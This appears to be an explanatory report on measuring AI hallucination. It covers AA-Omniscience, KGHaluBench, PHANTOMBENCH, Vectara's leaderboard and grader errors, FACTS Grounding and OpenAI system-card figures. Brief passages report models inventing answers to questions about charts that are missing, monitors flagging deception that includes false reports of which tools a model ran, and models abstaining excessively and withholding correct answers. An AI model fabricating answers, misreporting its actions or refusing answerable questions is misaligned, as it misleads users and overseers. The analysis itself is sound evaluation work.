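A question of this kind has a 37% chance of getting a false answer from Model A. If the model gives an answer, the chance that it is false is 39%. The 86% hallucination rate is how often the model says something false when it fails to produce the right answer. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions the model did not get right gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly (here 86% × 43% = 37%). A reader who has the hallucination rate but not the accuracy can't do this calculation.

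Because of this denominator, a model can get a worse rate by learning more. A model with 500 right answers, 250 wrong ones and 250 abstentions has a rate of 50%. If its developer teaches it the answers to 200 of the questions it abstained on, it will have 700 right answers, the same 250 wrong ones and 50 abstentions. Its rate will rise to 83%, even though it makes no new false statements.

In the index, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which is also a choice. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, Model A scores 57 − 37*L* per hundred questions and Model B scores 30 − 7*L*. The two scores are equal when *L* is 0.9. If *L* is lower, the user is better off with Model A, despite its hallucination rate of 86%.

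A model that abstained on every question would have an index and a hallucination rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that an index of zero would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Only three of those 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of only 16%, but Jackson and colleagues place it among the models with "higher reliability" because its hallucination rate was 26%.

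That label depends on the denominator. The published figures imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and Haiku about 22%, which is a real advantage for Haiku. But Haiku also gave far fewer right answers. Of the answers each model gave, ignoring partly correct ones, 56% of GPT-5's and 58% of Haiku's were wrong, so a user had no more reason to trust an answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5.

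In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the test. It removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new set has 3,000 questions, all private. Net scores fell by only 2 points on average, so better models account for nearly all of the rise since 2025.

The table below gives recent results along with the effort setting, which controls how much computation a model uses for each answer. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the figures for Claude Fable 5.2. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones.

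| Model and effort | Date | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | Latest leaderboard | 79% | 67 | ≈57% | ≈12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 17 November | ≈65–79% | ≈45–67 | 59% | ≈12–21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 28 October | 58% | 54 | 11% | ≈4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 28 October | ≈65% | 48 | 50% | ≈17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 28 October | 48% | 46 | 4% | ≈2% |

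Astra's accuracy is second only to that of Fable 5.2, so it should lie between Opus's 65% and Fable's 79%. Astra therefore answered between an eighth and a fifth of all the questions wrongly. Of the answers it gave, between about 14% and 24% were wrong. Those are respectable figures for hard questions answered from memory, but a user who can't tell which answers are wrong still has to check them all.

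The 59% does show that Astra is bad at recognizing which questions it can't answer correctly. When it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one, even though the prompt had told it to abstain. Gemini 4 Argon almost never did. This is useful information for a company that wants a model to hand difficult cases to a human, and accuracy alone would not reveal it.

The rate is much less useful for judging progress, because it can rise even when a model answers fewer questions wrongly. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version of OpenAI's flagship, had a rate of 50% in October, so by this measure the flagship seems to have got worse. But if the flagship's accuracy had risen from 60% to 70%, for example, the share of all questions it answered wrongly would have fallen from 20% to 18%.

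The lowest hallucination rate also doesn't identify the best model. Fable 5.2 has about five times the rate of Gemini 4 Carbon, but it gets 21 more questions in every hundred right and only about eight more wrong. On these figures, Fable is the better choice unless a wrong answer does nearly three times as much harm as a right answer does good. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters can't store much information about 42 professional subjects, so it presumably declines nearly every question.

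A model's hallucination rate can also vary with its effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

Artificial Analysis also uses these scores in its overall ranking of models, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for the absence of hallucination, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon each get about ten points from the two parts together, although their net scores are 13 points apart. A program that refused every question would get five points, all for the absence of hallucination.

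### Two models with the same alignment score

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case in which abstention accounts for most of the difference between two models. The benchmark picks random people, places and things from Wikidata, a public database of about 118 million entries. The model being tested has to write an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. Software sorts the responses into abstentions, hallucinations (the overview doesn't match the subject's Wikipedia description) and "aligned" responses (the overview does match), then checks the three facts in the aligned ones.

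Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two small open models, both produced aligned overviews for 38.8% of the questions. Llama abstained on 31.2% and hallucinated on 30.0%. Gemma abstained on only 2.5% and hallucinated on 58.7%. The same responses give three different comparisons, depending on the denominator:

| Hallucinated overviews divided by | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 30% | 59% |
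| Responses other than abstentions | 44% | 60% |
| Responses that were not aligned | 49% | 96% |

Robertson and colleagues use the middle row for their main results. That row leaves out the abstentions that made Llama safer, so the gap between the models shrinks to 17 points. The bottom row uses Artificial Analysis' denominator and widens the gap to 47 points. All three rows are arithmetically correct, and a vendor could choose whichever made its model look best.

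The two models probably had similar knowledge. In the responses that passed the first filter, both also got about 52% of individual facts wrong. But Llama may have known something about the subjects it declined to discuss, and the first filter agreed with human judges only 79% of the time.

A model that abstains often can still hallucinate often when it answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, and half of the overviews it did write were hallucinated. GPT-5-mini declined 50%, and about 8% of its overviews were hallucinated. The full GPT-5 had almost the same hallucination rate as GPT-5-mini but declined only 10%, so it gave useful overviews of many more subjects. A buyer who compared only the hallucination rates of these two models would miss that difference.

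### Asking about things that don't exist

One way to make abstention easier to grade is to ask questions for which it is always the right response. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined pieces of real names to create 62,411 nonexistent concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and every response that didn't counted as a hallucination. Because no answer can be correct, the hallucination rate is the same whether the denominator is all questions or only those the model did not answer correctly.

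The wording of the question made a large difference. Six small open models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Larger commercial models had the same weakness. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6% of invented technical terms when asked whether they existed, but explained 42% of them when asked what they meant. A question about a term's meaning assumes that the term exists, and models tend to answer as if it does. Someone unsure whether a term is real would do well to ask about that first.

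Part of the gap may come from the test itself. One of its invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis", but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader could work out what the phrase would mean. If a model gives that sensible reading without a caveat, the benchmark counts it as a hallucination. This can't explain the results for made-up festivals and train crashes, where any date or place a model supplies is invented.

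Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts, such as entermolecule chemistry, correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare real concepts and at 0.31 with abstention on common ones. So a model that makes up an answer about an imaginary disease will probably also make one up about an obscure real disease.

A test made only of invented concepts can't detect excessive caution, since a program that always abstained would get a perfect score. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked about common real concepts. The models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on the real ones, so some of their apparent skill at spotting fakes was reluctance to answer.

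Abstentions can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them closely and found false information in 11. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that no such event was well documented, but then described a real-sounding incident in Atlanta that the researchers marked as hallucinated. A grader that checks only for "I don't know" would count this response as a success.

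### How far the results carry over

AA-Omniscience tests memory, but many products search the web before answering. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps chatbots recognise that a concept is invented, probably because it finds no matches. Rates measured without search may therefore overstate how often such products hallucinate. Memory still matters, because a model has to know what to search for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Some hospitals and government agencies also can't let a model send queries to the web.

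Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested each one on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. A model that gets a fifth of these questions wrong will make far fewer errors on ordinary ones. But it might guess more often on those, because ordinary users rarely tell it to abstain when unsure.

Filtering machine-written questions for difficulty can favor those with wrong official answers, because good models will "fail" them and they will look hard. The revisions in version 1.1 confirm that some faulty questions had got through. Even a few matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining errors. If 3% of the current questions had wrong official answers and Fable 5.2 answered all of them correctly, they would make up a quarter of its supposed errors, and its true hallucination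 rate would be 50% instead of 57%.

Needless refusals are harder to see in these scores. The net score gives an abstention zero whether the model had no likely answer or was 95% confident in one, and abstaining lowers the hallucination rate in both cases. Gemini 4 Argon answered about half of the questions correctly and abstained on nearly all the rest. Perhaps it could not have answered any of those correctly, in which case its judgement is superb, or perhaps it withheld many correct answers. Testers could find out by running the questions again with an instruction always to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with SimpleQA. If Argon's accuracy rose from 48% to 50%, its caution would have withheld very few correct answers. If it rose to 65%, Argon would have achieved its 4% hallucination rate while withholding correct answers to about one question in six.

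## Vectara's leaderboard for summaries and the errors of automatic graders

AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, while the hallucination leaderboard from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, measures how often a model's summary of a given article contains something the article doesn't support. In August 2025 the best models on it had rates below 1%, and people still quote those figures as if they described chatbots in general. Later that year Vectara switched to longer and harder articles, and several leading models scored above 10%. Both sets of figures depend on the program that grades the summaries, which can make more mistakes than the models it grades.

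### How the leaderboard works

Vectara asks the model to summarise each article using only the information in it. Vectara's own grading model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then compares the summary with the article and gives it a score from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara leaves out any article the model declines to summarise, and reports the share of articles the model did summarise as the "answer rate".

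Vectara's leaderboard measures whether a summary is faithful to its source text, so even a true detail counts as an error if the source doesn't support it. *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, which introduced the leaderboard in November 2023, includes a short news item about police finding plants in "an elaborate grow house". Google's PaLM summarised it as a find of cannabis worth about £100,000. The plants probably were cannabis, but the item did not name them or give a price, so both details were unsupported.

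A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining difficult articles. Suppose it would make errors in 10 of 100 summaries, and it declines five of those ten articles. Its hallucination rate falls from 10% to 5.3% (5 out of 95), and its answer rate is 95%, just enough for Vectara's chart of the top 25 models. The old version of the leaderboard prevented this by scoring only the 831 documents that every model had summarised. A program that copied out the whole article would have had a hallucination rate of 0%. Vectara accepts this, and says that the quality of summaries needs a separate test.

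### From short articles to long ones

The original set had about 1,000 documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. Their median length was about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). One document was a single sentence about a Bollywood stunt choreographer. PaLM's chat version turned it into a full paragraph that credited him with another director's film and misidentified his brother as his son.

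The replacement set has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. They cover technology, stocks, sport, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. Vectara classes about half of them as complex, such as a passage from a technical manual on how a processor starts up.

The table below compares scores for the same or closely related models. The older scores come from Vectara's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard* reproduces. The newer ones come from Vectara's announcement of the new set, except for Finix, whose score dates from May 2026.

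| Model | Old set, August 2025 | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Finix-S1-32B | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high effort), 4.9% (minimal) | above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5% (version 4) | above 10% (version 4.5) |
| Gemini Pro | 2.6% (version 2.5, preview) | 13.6% (version 3) |

Vectara changed the prompt and the grader as well as the articles. The old leaderboard used HHEM-2.1, and the current one uses HHEM-2.3, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*. The articles must still explain part of the increase, because Vectara found higher hallucination rates for the longer and more complex articles in the new set.

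Length matters partly because one error fails the whole summary. If each claim has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five claims has a 2.5% chance of failing, and one with 40 claims an 18% chance. A model can therefore look much worse on long articles even if it makes errors at the same rate per claim.

The small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did far better than Gemini 3 Pro, which was then one of the most capable models. Vectara does not explain this. My best guess is that models that reason at length may draw more conclusions of their own, which the prompt forbids.

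### How the old figures survive

On 831 documents, Finix's 0.6% corresponds to five bad summaries, and the 0.7% of the runner-up, Gemini 2.0 Flash, corresponds to six. First place therefore depended on one summary, probably of a short news story. A buyer who sees only "0.7% hallucination rate" cannot tell that the difference was so small.

Vectara's documentation calls the summarisation rate "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?*, which first appeared on Vectara's website, promoted Intel's small Neural-Chat-7B model by citing its rate of 2.8%, against 3% for GPT-4. A testimonial on Intel's website, titled *Vectara*, said the model had "set a new benchmark". By August 2025 a newer grader had reversed the order, with GPT-4 at 1.8% and Intel's model at 2.6%.

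Old figures are also still presented as current. In December 2025, after Vectara had replaced the set, The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* listed Finix's 0.6% under "Current Market Standings", though it explained that the test concerns information missing from the source text. Lenz, a site that checks claims, collected evidence on whether models hallucinate less than 5% of the time. One of its sources, a January 2026 article, cites rates below 1% on Vectara's leaderboard as a sign of general improvement. Another shows how much a model's rate can differ between tests, since Grok 3 had a rate of 2.1% on Vectara's old set and 94% on a test of whether chatbots cite news articles correctly.

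### Why a program grades the summaries

Vectara's documentation gives sensible reasons for using an automatic grader. New models appear constantly, and people would have to label another batch of summaries for each one. Other developers can also run the same grader on their own systems. And checking a summary is easier than consistently writing faithful ones, because the grader is given the article and needs little outside knowledge. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also describes HHEM as faster and cheaper than using a large language model as the judge. The OECD does not vet the tools in the catalogue, so a listing is not an endorsement.

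Vectara also has a commercial interest. It sells access to HHEM and to a program that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the harder set ends by offering both. Its model Mockingbird-2-Echo was fifth on the August 2025 leaderboard, with a hallucination rate of 0.9% as measured by Vectara's own grader. To Vectara's credit, its researchers have published some unflattering test results for HHEM.

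### What grader errors do to a rate

A grader can miss real hallucinations and it can flag sound summaries. If *p* is the true share of summaries with a hallucination, *s* the share of those that the grader catches, and *f* the share of sound summaries that it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 1% of a model's summaries contain errors, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 3% of the accurate summaries. The reported error rate would be 0.9% + 2.97%, or about 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate, and more than three-quarters of the flagged summaries would be accurate. A second model with twice as many real errors would get about 4.7%, which is less than a quarter higher than the first model's reported rate.

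Missed errors lower the measured rate. If the grader misses half of the hallucinations and flags no accurate summaries, a true rate of 2% appears as 1%.

For the very low rates vendors like to quote, missed hallucinations are a bigger worry than false flags. HHEM flagged 0.7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about that share. But the published figure puts no limit on how many hallucinations HHEM missed.

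### How well graders agree with people

Researchers often measure a grader by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries it catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Random guessing gives 50%. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, tested the open version of HHEM-2.1 on four collections of human-labelled summaries. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 53% to 77%, averaging 66%. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* advertises the model as better at detecting hallucinations than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but the newer GPT-4o beat the open version on all four collections, averaging 77%.

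The lowest score, 53%, came from FaithBench, which is an unfair test of HHEM because Bao and colleagues built it from summaries on which several detectors, including HHEM, disagreed. Ordinary summaries should be easier to grade.

Still, 66% gives a rough idea of how much a low reported rate could understate the true one. If HHEM had a balanced accuracy of 66% on the old leaderboard and wrongly flagged almost nothing, it would have caught only about a third of the hallucinations. A reported 0.7% would then mean a true rate of about 2.2%. The true rate was probably lower than that if the leaderboard's short news stories were easier to grade than the four collections.

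Vectara's own tables show how much the choice of grader matters. The models below have exactly the same answer rates and average summary lengths in November 2023 and August 2025, so Vectara almost certainly graded the same summaries twice:

| Model | HHEM-1.0, 2023 | HHEM-2.1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |
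| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% |

Claude 2's rate doubled while GPT-4's fell by 40%. The set of documents that every model had summarised may have changed slightly between the two dates, but that could hardly explain such large changes in opposite directions.

Human readers are an imperfect standard too. FaithBench's annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, some first-round scores were as low as 0. After discussion, agreement reached 0.75 when annotators only had to separate clearly faithful summaries from clearly bad ones, and 0.58 when they also had to identify questionable cases.

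Tamber and colleagues found that examples help a grader considerably. Their system, FaithJudge, gives a language model other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. Its balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84%. Its ranking of ten models differed from the ranking based on human labels on six of the 45 pairs, compared with 16 for Vectara's old leaderboard. However, people must first annotate several summaries of every article.

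Even FaithJudge would measure rare errors poorly in summaries as difficult as FaithBench's. It caught 322 of 396 clearly bad summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones, or 13%. With those error rates, a model that hallucinated in 1% of its summaries would be reported as hallucinating in 14%.

### Several judges and no credit for evasion

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark also tests faithfulness to a supplied document, but it uses more than one grader. It has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). In some, the model must write a summary, and in others it must find facts or compare ideas. A response fails if one factual claim lacks support.

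Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every response, and the final score was the average of their verdicts. The judges tended to rate their own output higher, by 3.23% on average, so using a single judge would have given that model's developer an advantage.

Averaging reduces favouritism, but it does not remove errors that the judges share. Compared with human labels, GPT-4o passed 32% of the unfaithful responses and failed 17% of the faithful ones. Gemini passed 56% and failed 5%. If 10% of a model's responses were unfaithful, the judges' error rates would lead GPT-4o to put the figure at 22%, Gemini at 9% and Claude at 16%. The average of the three is about 16%, which is further from the true 10% than Gemini's estimate alone.

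FACTS also penalises evasion, counting a response as inaccurate if all three judges agree that it does not address the request. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter might reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". That reply is faithful to the financial report but does not explain the fall. Penalising evasion lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Vectara's leaderboard, by contrast, would leave a refusal out of its hallucination rate and could pass a vague summary.

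In December 2025 Google updated the benchmark, keeping the requests but using two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared the judges with human labels on 320 responses. The published figures imply that Gemini passed 51% of the unfaithful responses and failed 17% of the faithful ones, while GPT-5 passed 32% and failed 27%. A program that passed every response would have agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, more often than either judge. Because such a program would have caught no hallucinations, the researchers chose judges by a measure that gives weight to both kinds of response.

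If these error rates held across the benchmark, a model that was always faithful would score only about 78%. The top score in December was 74%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there may be less room for improvement than there seems. The error rates probably vary between models, so this is only a rough estimate.

The change of judges had a large effect. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a score of 87.8%, reported by Google itself, for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That score appears to come from the first version. In the second version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74% on the same requests. Someone who compared the two scores without checking the version might conclude that the model had become much less reliable.

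GPT-5 failed 30% of the time on this benchmark, compared with more than 10% on Vectara's new set and as little as 1.4% on the old one. All three figures measure how faithful the model was to a document it was given.

FACTS Grounding is now one of four tests in a larger suite. The others cover questions about images, questions answered from memory, and questions that require web search. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 68.8%. Google designed the suite, supplies one of the two judges for the grounding test, and makes the top-scoring model, although Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, keeps some of the questions private to discourage cheating.

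The suite's results are good evidence that faithfulness should not be used as a measure of general truthfulness. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62% on grounding but 31% on questions from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36% on grounding and 57% from memory. A buyer who used only one of these tests to choose between them would get the model that scored lower on the other.

Newer models have done better on parts of the suite. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 86% on search and 79% on questions from memory, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. There has also been progress on a narrower test of faithfulness, *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026), which asked models 204 questions about figures that did not appear in a very long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never invented the missing evidence, and GPT-5.5 avoided doing so 98% of the time. With only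 204 questions, a model with a perfect score could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.

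## OpenAI's published factual error rates for ChatGPT

Vectara and Google test whether a model keeps to a document they give it. OpenAI measures errors on prompts drawn from ChatGPT conversations, in which people usually ask questions without supplying a document. It publishes the results in system cards, which describe the safety tests it ran on a new model. In December 2025 it reported hallucination rates below 1% for GPT-5.2 in five professional subjects. The same card showed that GPT-5.2 usually answered questions about pictures it had not received. OpenAI has since changed both the conversations it tests and the errors it counts, so its earlier and later figures are not directly comparable.

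### Below 1% and 88.8% in the same card

For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before it replies, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access checked the replies for factual errors. OpenAI also looked separately at prompts on five subjects: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. When GPT-5.2 Thinking could browse the web, its hallucination rate was below 1% in all five.

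In another test, OpenAI took questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, and removed the images. A good response would point out that the chart was missing. GPT-5.2 answered anyway in 88.8% of cases when the prompt had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and in 54% when the rules were looser. GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the time under both sets of rules.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. The first is the error rate in what the model wrote in typical conversations, where it could look things up. The second is how often it invented an answer to questions that nobody could answer, which were chosen to test whether it would admit that. If one conversation in 10,000 had a missing image, and GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 88.8% of those, the failure would affect fewer than one conversation in 11,000. The average error rate in ordinary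 use can therefore be very low even if the model fails almost every time in some rare situation.

The strict rules partly explain the failure, because a model allowed to output only an integer cannot report that the chart is missing without breaking them. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 prioritized following instructions over abstaining. But the 54% under looser rules is still much worse than GPT-5.1's result. The failure also matters for companies that build the model into other software, which often requires a bare number. If a scanned invoice fails to upload, an invented total could go straight into the accounts.

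OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the 88.8% figure, but it classed the test as one of deception, so someone who read only the card's section on hallucinations would miss it. The deception section also gives a rate for real traffic. Before release, automated monitors checked the model's reasoning in a large sample of conversations and flagged GPT-5.2 as deceptive 1.6% of the time, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deception here included fabricated facts and citations, but also false reports about which tools the model had run.

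### From wrong claims to wrong answers

OpenAI reported both the share of claims in the GPT-5.2 replies that contained a factual error and the share of replies that contained at least one major error. The same replies can have a very low rate by the first measure and a much higher one by the second.

Suppose each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. A single claim is right with probability 1 − p, and all *n* claims in an answer are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

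share of answers with at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.8% of claims are wrong, errors are independent, and every answer has 10 claims, 7.7% of answers contain at least one error (1 − 0.992¹⁰). With 20 claims per answer, the share is 14.8%.

Errors are rarely independent, however. A model that confuses two people with the same name will probably get the birthplace, the employer and the dates wrong together. Suppose 1,000 answers of ten claims each contain 80 false claims, a claim-level error rate of 0.8%. If each false claim is in a different answer, 8% of the answers contain an error. If the false claims come in groups of four, only 2% do, and if eight answers are entirely wrong, 0.8% do. Independent errors would give a share close to the 8% maximum. When errors cluster, fewer people get an answer with an error, but those answers contain more errors.

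The card presents its actual rates in charts. According to Aigazine, a small AI news site, GPT-5.2 had errors in 0.8% of claims and major errors in 5.8% of responses. Another set of figures comes from Mashable, as quoted in the blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), which puts the average hallucination rate at 10.9% and adds that it falls when browsing is on. The likeliest explanation is that 10.9% is the response-level rate without browsing and 5.8% the rate with it. On that reading, the three models compare as follows:

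| Model | Claims with an error, browsing on | Responses with a major error, browsing on | Responses with a major error, browsing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

The 5.8% is below the 7.7% from the formula, but this does not show how strongly the errors cluster, because the answers may have had more or fewer than ten claims and the two rates count different errors. The rate for claims includes any factual error, while the rate for responses includes only major ones. If half of the wrong claims were major errors, the formula would give 3.9% for answers of ten claims. The share of responses with an error of any size must be at least 5.8%, and is probably higher.

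The "below 1%" rate in five subjects almost certainly refers to claims rather than responses. OpenAI's sentence does not specify a unit, but the table shows that 5.8% of all responses contained a major error. The rate therefore does not mean that 99 in 100 long tax memos would be free of mistakes. If 1% of claims were wrong and a memo contained 40 claims, the chance of at least one error would be 33%, assuming errors were independent.

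Browsing appears to have nearly halved GPT-5.2's response-level error rate. The rate a customer sees would depend on how often the model searches. If it used the web for a third of its answers, and those were no harder than the rest, the overall rate would be about 9%. The rate with browsing may also be a little too low, because the model and its grader both search the web. A chatbot that found KPMG's false account of UBS might repeat it, and a grader that found the same report might mark the claim as correct.

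The change from GPT-5.1 also looks larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. The share of wrong claims fell by 47%, or 0.7 percentage points, and the share of responses with a major error fell by 34%, or 3 percentage points. Aigazine wrote of a drop of "roughly 30 to 40 percent" and called it one of the biggest improvements in the GPT-5 series, while OpenAI described the model as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessor. Both descriptions fit these figures. The fall in the share of wrong claims was smaller when measured from GPT-5, at 27%, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 on that measure.

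### "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims"

In May 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), reports that the new model produced "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than the old one on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, but it doesn't give either model's error rate. A drop from 20% of claims to 9.5% would be a 52.5% reduction, and so would a drop from 0.2% to 0.095%, so the percentage alone doesn't show whether either model is accurate enough for a doctor to use.

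The wording also leaves open whether OpenAI compared the number of false claims or the share of claims that were false. The difference matters if the new model makes more or fewer claims than the old one. Suppose 1,000 answers from the old model contain 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them false, and 1,000 answers from the new model contain 7,000 claims, 475 of them false. The number of false claims falls by 52.5%, partly because the new model makes fewer claims. The share that is false falls by only 32%, from 10% to 6.8%.

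Counting false claims can also make a more accurate model look worse. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* describes an earlier OpenAI system card in which the most accurate of three models also made the most claims, and so produced more true claims and more false ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has some evidence against the idea that shorter answers explain the advertised 52.5% reduction in errors. That suspicion was reasonable in May, because the launch post also promised "tighter and more to-the-point" replies. On HealthBench, a set of conversations about health, average answer length rose 11%, from 1,724 characters for GPT-5.3 Instant to 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant. On the version for clinicians, it rose 21%. If the number of claims in the high-stakes answers also rose by 11%, and the 52.5% refers to a count of errors, then the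 error rate fell by 57%, slightly more than advertised.

Health conversations are only part of the high-stakes set, and an answer can get longer without making more claims. Still, the card reports hallucinations as a percentage of claims, so the 52.5% is probably a reduction in that percentage. If so, answer length is not a problem. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by publishing the two rates with the reduction.

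OpenAI also chose which reductions to advertise. The card describes three sets of prompts: a "primary" set representative of ordinary fact-heavy conversations, a set of high-stakes questions, and a set of conversations in which users had flagged an error. The launch post quotes reductions of 52.5% for the high-stakes set and 37.3% for the flagged conversations, but gives no figure for the primary set. The card describes the improvement as significant on all three sets and largest in high-stakes subjects, so the number in the headlines was apparently the best of the three.

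When the share of wrong claims falls, the share of answers containing an error usually falls by a smaller percentage. If the share of wrong claims fell from 2% to 0.95%, the share of ten-claim answers with an error would fall by about half, from 18% to 9%. For 50-claim answers, it would fall by 40%, from 64% to 38%.

### The August 2026 card

OpenAI published *GPT-5.6* (2026) when it next changed ChatGPT's default models, to updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Like the May card, it uses the three prompt sets and a language model with web access as the grader, and it reports rates for both claims and responses. A response now fails if it contains any factual error, whereas in December only a major error counted, so the response-level rates from before and after the change are not comparable.

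In both cards, OpenAI also clearly warns that it selected the prompts to show where its models are most likely to hallucinate, and that the resulting rates "do not reflect production prevalence", meaning how common errors are in everyday use. This is better than letting readers assume that a test represents their own experience. But the cards therefore contain no estimate of the everyday rate, which the December test had at least tried to approximate.

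Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's were more than 60% lower on the high-stakes set, but only about 30% lower on the primary set and the flagged conversations. OpenAI does not specify in the text whether these reductions apply to claims or responses, and it gives the absolute rates only in a chart.

Shorter answers could explain some of the drop in the share of responses containing an error. Sol's HealthBench answers were 21% shorter than those of GPT-5.5 Instant. If 1% of claims are wrong, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 16 lowers its chance of containing an error from 18.2% to 14.9%, without making any claim more reliable. That is a relative reduction of 18%, far too small to account for the 60% reduction. Sol also scored higher on HealthBench, which suggests that its answers were not simply vaguer, at least about health.

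The flagged conversations have a different weakness, because they contain questions that earlier models got wrong. For example, an old model and a new one might each get 5% of all questions wrong, with half of the questions the old model gets wrong also missed by the new one. A test made only of the old model's failures would then give the old model an error rate of 100% and the new one 50%, even though the two are equally accurate overall. Users can also flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably misses many of the most convincing ones.

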